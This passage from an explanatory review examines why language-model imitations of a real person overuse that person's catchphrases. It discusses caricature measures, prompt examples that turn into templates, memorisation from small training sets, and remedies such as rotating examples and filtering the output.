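Rosmine found that ordinary fine-tuning left a gap between machine and human writing in longer texts, and proposed Distribution Fine-Tuning, which trains a model to match human texts both individually and as a collection. With this method, three consecutive sentences began with the same word 18.6 per cent of the time, close to the 17.4 per cent in human texts. For a model with 14 billion weights, a measure of the distance between machine and human texts fell from 0.037 to 0.018, but the distance in word frequencies hardly changed, from 0.0039 to 0.0036. Stray non-English characters still appeared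 in 8.1 per cent of texts.

The detector Pangram classified a sample of 100 of these texts as entirely human. Pangram also missed almost all the excerpts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which makes this result less remarkable. Rosmine has not published the algorithm and offers it as a paid service or to collaborators, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the tests.

A private person is also harder to copy because there is less text to train on. Rosmine trained on 185,000 documents, while Marta may have left a few thousand short messages. From so little text, a model can learn her most common expressions, but it has few examples of how rarely she used the others.

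## Why a copy overuses the person's own catchphrases

Sharpening and self-copying can make a model overuse any phrase, including one that Marta really uses. Copying a person adds other causes, because the builder shows or tells the model what that person typically says. The evidence for these added causes is uneven and comes mostly from fictional characters, social groups or synthetic text. No known experiment varies one cause at a time in a copy of a real person.

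### What makes an imitation a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as an imitation that both differs from a text by nobody in particular and exaggerates what sets its subject apart. If Marta's copy wrote like a lawyer, it would be a poor likeness but not a caricature, because it wouldn't exaggerate any of her traits.

The researchers had GPT-4 write as members of social groups, for example as a conservative posting a forum comment about health, and collected 100 texts for each combination of group and topic. They trained a classifier to separate these texts from comments GPT-4 wrote on the same topic as just "a person". If the classifier does no better than chance, the texts do not distinguish the group and cannot be caricatures.

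To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 write as a member of the group with no topic at all. From the words that distinguished these texts from the neutral person's comments, they built a scale running from the topic to the persona. The score is

exaggeration = (g − t) / (p − t)

where g is the average position of the group's comments on the topic, t that of the neutral person's comments on the topic, and p that of the group's texts without a topic. A score of 0 means that the comments keep to the topic as closely as anybody's would. A score of 1 means that they are as much about the persona as if there were no topic. With invented positions of −0.2 for t, 0.3 for p and 0.2 for g, the score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

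The classifier distinguished every group from the neutral person more often than chance. Exaggeration was highest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships, and fell as the topics became more specific. It was also high for nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. The nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity when asked about computers and electronics. If the effect of topic carries over to individuals, Marta's copy will exaggerate her manner more when asked "how are things?" than when asked about the number 12 bus.

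This method compares a persona with the model's own idea of that persona, so it cannot show whether the real Marta says "mind you" as often as her copy does. The only way to find out is to compare how often the phrase appears in the copy's output and in her own writing.

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos looked for the parts of a persona's description that cause the exaggeration. They turned answers to an American election survey into personas that posted and followed one another on a simulated social network. With full descriptions, supporters of the two parties hardly followed each other. The researchers then deleted the lines about whom the persona loved or hated, which party it belonged to and how it had voted. They kept its ideology and the issues it considered most important. Links between the parties rose to nearly the level found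 in real Twitter networks, although no version matched every real measurement. Adding non-political preferences did not reduce the polarisation.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them, and that a prompt turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. Only the persona text changed between conditions, so the experiment was well controlled, but this explanation is still a hypothesis. The experiment concerned political views, though a model could treat a catchphrase in a persona description the same way.

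### Sample sentences that become templates

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026), a paper on special education in Taiwan, gives the clearest figure for an overused phrase. GPT-5.4 wrote synthetic interviews between parents and teachers from instructions that included one example of what a parent might say, "Teacher, what should we do about this". That sentence appeared in more than 25 of 60 interviews, even though the prompts called for eight different types of parent.

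Chen and Ou noticed this during development but do not report a comparison batch without the example sentence. Some worried parents would say it anyway, but it is hard to see why one exact sentence would appear in over 40 per cent of the interviews unless the model was using the example as a template.

Companies that sell voice models warn of the same effect. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) says that the model follows sample phrases closely and may overuse them until it sounds robotic. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* gives similar advice, but its wording is so close to OpenAI's that it may not be independent confirmation. Neither company publishes a count of how often the model repeats the phrases.

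Copies of real people provide some evidence too. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, built copies of six financial influencers who answer followers on a Taiwanese investment forum. One version retrieved nine of the influencer's old exchanges and put them in the prompt. It often repeated an old reply word for word, even when that reply didn't fit the new comment. However, models differ in how much they copy. In the test with Amazon reviews, only Gemini 3 Pro copied its samples on a large scale.

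A small set of samples also misrepresents how often the person uses a phrase. Suppose Marta uses an expression in one message out of 50, and one of the five messages in the prompt contains it. Its rate in the samples is then one in five, ten times its real rate. Each such expression has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in five random messages (1 − 0.98⁵), but a person has many of them, so a few will appear. Choosing messages because they sound typical of Marta makes the problem worse.

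### Lists of habits without rates

Many builders also write a description of how the person speaks. The template in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* has a space for "common phrases". A character sheet in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) lists catchphrases for Gollum, from *The Lord of the Rings*, including "My precious", "We wants it" and "Stupid fat hobbits". Neither the template nor the character sheet specifies how often or when the model should use the phrases.

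The influencer study automates this step. A language model reads the influencer's past exchanges and extracts claims about speaking style, for example that one influencer often uses thumbs-up and heart emojis when replying to fans. For each new comment, a search program adds the three most relevant style claims to the prompt. In the published version of the extraction prompt, each claim also gets a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score measures how sure the model is that the habit exists, not how often it occurs, so an expression that Marta uses once a year could score 0.9.

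The worked example in that prompt shows how a reaction to one event can be mistaken for a general habit. In it, Sun Wukong, the monkey hero of a Chinese novel, has just received a name for the first time. He cries "Good, good, good!" and says his new name over and over. The example answer concludes, with a confidence of 0.7, that he repeats phrases or sentences when speaking. He may well do so elsewhere in the novel, but in this scene he repeats himself because he is overjoyed. A copy that receives only the conclusion could repeat itself even in calm, everyday conversation.

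Such lists probably cause overuse, but nobody has tested a list that says how often the person uses each phrase against the same list without those rates. The nearest direct evidence comes from *ChatHaruhi*, an early system for playing fictional characters. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) remark that verbal tics added to a character's description showed up in the output, but they did not count how often. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, offers the hypothesis that partial or mild traits may be the hardest to simulate reliably. If this holds for speech, it will be harder to get a model to use an expression now and then, as most people do, than constantly or never.

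### Requests to reuse famous lines

Some designers want the repetition. Li and colleagues wanted fans to relive classic scenes, but found in early trials that chat models avoided repeating lines already in the prompt. They attributed this to assistant training, in which models often have to produce several different options or titles. So they instructed the model to "reuse the original lines from the novel" whenever a question related to the story.

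This made sense for fictional characters and the models of 2023. The same instruction could do harm with a newer model that already follows its samples too closely, or with a copy of a real person, who has no famous scenes to relive. Li and colleagues also used their method to generate more than 31,000 of the roughly 54,000 dialogues in a dataset they intended for training smaller models. A model trained on these dialogues may learn to quote famous lines even without the instruction. Li and colleagues did not measure how much the instruction increased quotation.

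### Thin descriptions

When a description is vague, the model tends to fill in the rest of the person with whatever is typical of the group. If the prompt says only that Marta is a retired bus driver, her former job is nearly all the model has to distinguish her from other people. The personas in *CoMPosT* were described just as briefly, often in a single word, so their exaggeration fits this explanation. The copy of a grandmother that added Spanish phrases she never used fits it too.

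More detail helps only if it is the right kind. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), language models filled in personas themselves. The more freedom the models had, the more positive the descriptions became, with words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and the more biased the resulting simulations were. Real details can also fail to help. For example, non-political preferences did not reduce the simulated polarisation. Similarly, a model can't work out when Marta says "mind you" from the fact that she likes crosswords.

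A thin description of a person explains stereotyped wording better than it explains the overuse of a real catchphrase, because the model must have learned the catchphrase from somewhere. Stereotype and catchphrase can overlap, though. "Not on my bus" is Marta's own phrase, but a model might also produce it for any bus driver.

### Small training sets read many times

Fine-tuning usually goes through the training text several times, and each pass, or epoch, makes the model more likely to produce the exact sentences in that text. *Crafting a Personalized Language Model from Instant Messaging Conversations* compares two sizes of training set for fine-tuning GPT-3 on instant messages. With 10,000 examples, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of the training text rose from 25 to about 55 per cent. With 1,000 examples, it reached 100 per cent. The model's builder took this as a possible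 sign of overfitting, even though the output never repeated an old message exactly.

*FictionalQA* (2025) provides more controlled evidence because it trained models on invented documents they could not have seen before. At the start, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of almost none of the documents. After enough passes through the documents, the strongest models could complete them all, while their score on documents left out of the training stayed near zero. The researchers kept their later experiments well under five passes to avoid this memorization.

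Larger collections seem safer. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained most of their author models for three passes over the author's available books and found little word-for-word copying. But memorisation tests are designed to detect long passages. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) avoided prompting models with fewer than 12 tokens of the training text, because shorter sequences often occur in unrelated texts. "Mind you" is far too short for such a test, so a model could pass and still overuse the phrase.

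Memorising a text does not by itself raise the rate of a catchphrase. If a third of Marta's training messages open with "mind you", a model that has memorised them all has still learned a rate of one third. Something else has to raise the rate, such as a low temperature or an unrepresentative sample. If she uses each of 100 expressions in 2 per cent of her messages, about eight of them will occur in three or more messages of a 50-message training set, which is at least three times their true rate. The model will learn to overuse them. In a set of 5,000 messages, the measured rate of each expression would almost always fall between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent.

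So there is good evidence that models memorise small training sets, but only an argument that this makes them overuse catchphrases. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) tested a different technique, in which a program raised the model's scores for words that tend to follow one another in an author's writing. When it raised them a lot, some of the texts fell into nonsensical loops, probably because the program favoured repeated words that the model would normally have avoided.

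### The occasion for a phrase

A copy that learns a person's catchphrase without learning why they use it will say it at the wrong time. Marta, for example, says "not on my bus" when she disapproves of something. The table extends the earlier example, in which she uses the phrase in 3 of 60 replies and her copy uses it in 24. It assumes that 20 of the 60 messages describe something she would disapprove of.

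| Replies with "not on my bus" | To things she disapproves of (of 20) | To other messages (of 40) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Copy that overuses the phrase | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Copy that places it at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last copy uses the phrase at exactly the right rate, but two of its three uses are misplaced, perhaps in reply to news of a grandchild. A phrase count should therefore separate messages that give the person a reason to use the phrase from messages that don't. Marta uses hers in 15 per cent of the first group and none of the second.

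A habit looks odd when a character repeats it with nothing to prompt it, as in an example from *PersonaArena*. In a simulated conversation, Henry, played by the open model Qwen3 32B, takes a small leather-bound notebook from his inside pocket five times in three rounds. Doing this once would suggest a careful man, but according to a comment on the scene, the repetition gives him surface consistency while making him seem mechanical. The model may also have been copying itself, since the earlier gestures were still in its input.

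Peng and colleagues tried to give their copies the missing reasons. Besides facts and style, their program extracts records of how the influencer reacted. Each record describes a situation, a probable state of mind and a way of responding. In one, the influencer is praised for being both diligent and beautiful, and answers in a relaxed and humorous way. Removing these records lowered the average style score from 61.6 to 57.8 out of 100, even though the prompt still included the style claims. This supports the idea that a copy needs information about the occasion to get the wording right.

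This evidence is limited because a language model gave the scores, using records of the same kind as its reference. Human raters found no clear difference in style between the full method, which averaged 3.64 out of 5, and plain retrieval, which averaged 3.72. The researchers recruited nine raters who had worked with the influencer for years, but counted only three raters' scores because the other six too often ranked the influencer's real reply as the least convincing.

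Even with such records, a copy's reply can be wrong for the occasion. When a follower remarked sarcastically that someone who picks 20 or 30 stocks a day can hardly miss, the real influencer told the follower not to watch and then complain. The copy's reply took the remark literally and agreed that picking stocks was tiring. When a fan wrote only "Thank you", the copy's reply was a question about whether "that matter" had been dealt with. The program had turned a question meant for one user into a general way of answering thanks. Peng and colleagues traced the mistake to a single record and fixed it by deleting the record, which would be much harder if the habit were in the model's weights.

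### How much repetition is right

A copy that repeats itself is often accurate, because real people repeat themselves. The Amazon reviewers reused whole sentences from one set of reviews to the next, and the influencers' replies to followers average between 8 and 34 characters, which leaves little room for anything but a few familiar formulas. A copy that never repeated itself would be wrong about all of them. It should repeat itself as often as the person does on the relevant occasions, and a remedy that pushes the rate below that also makes the copy inaccurate.

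A copy that uses a catchphrase at the same rate per message as the real person can still seem to overuse it. If Marta sends a friend two messages a week and opens a third of them with "mind you", the friend reads it less than once a week. Her copy might send the same friend 60 replies in an evening, and at the same rate, 20 of them would open that way. Nobody has read that many of the real Marta's messages at once. A builder may decide to reduce the phrase for the reader's comfort, though this makes the copy less faithful.

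### Comparing the remedies

Changing the examples from one reply to the next keeps any one of them from becoming a permanent template. Suppose Marta uses a phrase in 2 per cent of her messages, and a model uses it in 40 per cent of its replies when the samples in its prompt include it. With five fixed samples that include the phrase, the model's rate is 40 per cent. If a program instead draws five new messages for each reply, the phrase will be in the prompt about 10 per cent of the time, and the model's rate falls to about 4 per cent, which is still twice Marta's rate but far closer to it.

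Chen and Ou's results suggest that varying the examples between prompts at least does little harm. At a later stage of their project, each prompt contained five expert-written examples chosen at random. The resulting texts scored 0.613 for similarity to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.595 for texts written without examples. But the score averages over all the wording, so it could fail to reflect one overused sentence.

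Another option is to leave literal sample sentences out of the instructions, which Chen and Ou consider necessary to remove such phrases completely. Little is lost when the sentence is only an invented illustration. Leaving out a real person's writing could make the copy less faithful, because real samples brought imitations of emails and blog posts closer to their authors. The builder could keep real messages as changing examples and describe the person's habits in the instructions without quoting them.

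A style guide could also state how often the person uses a phrase, and when. OpenAI recommends something similar for voice assistants: a rule against reusing an opening within a set number of turns, and a list of phrases to keep. In its demonstration, a voice assistant that had confirmed everything with "Got it" began to vary its replies after it was given a rule against repeating any sentence. A rule that strict would be wrong for imitating most real people.

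A program could apply the rate more reliably than the model can. It would leave "not on my bus" out of the general description and add it to the prompt for 15 per cent of the messages that Marta would disapprove of. Even if the model used the phrase every time it was in the prompt, the rate would be right. This method is untested, and it depends on recognising the right occasion for the phrase, which the influencer copies sometimes failed to do.

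Filtering the output has worked best so far. Chen and Ou's program checked each batch of interviews for repeated openings, sentences taken from the prompt, and word sequences that appeared in more than 10 per cent of the texts. It had the model rewrite any interview with these problems, for up to three rounds, with a list of banned phrases in the prompt. The overused phrases appeared in less than 10 per cent of the final batch. That result partly reflects the researchers' choice of 10 per cent as the limit for repeated sequences.

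For a copy, each phrase would need its own limit. A general limit of 10 per cent would remove most of Marta's "mind you" openings, which belong in a third of her messages, and would let "not on my bus" appear twice as often as it should. Filtering also requires a batch of messages, which works when someone has a copy draft 50 emails or posts in advance. But a copy that chats live has to send each reply immediately, so its program would have to keep a running count across its earlier conversations.
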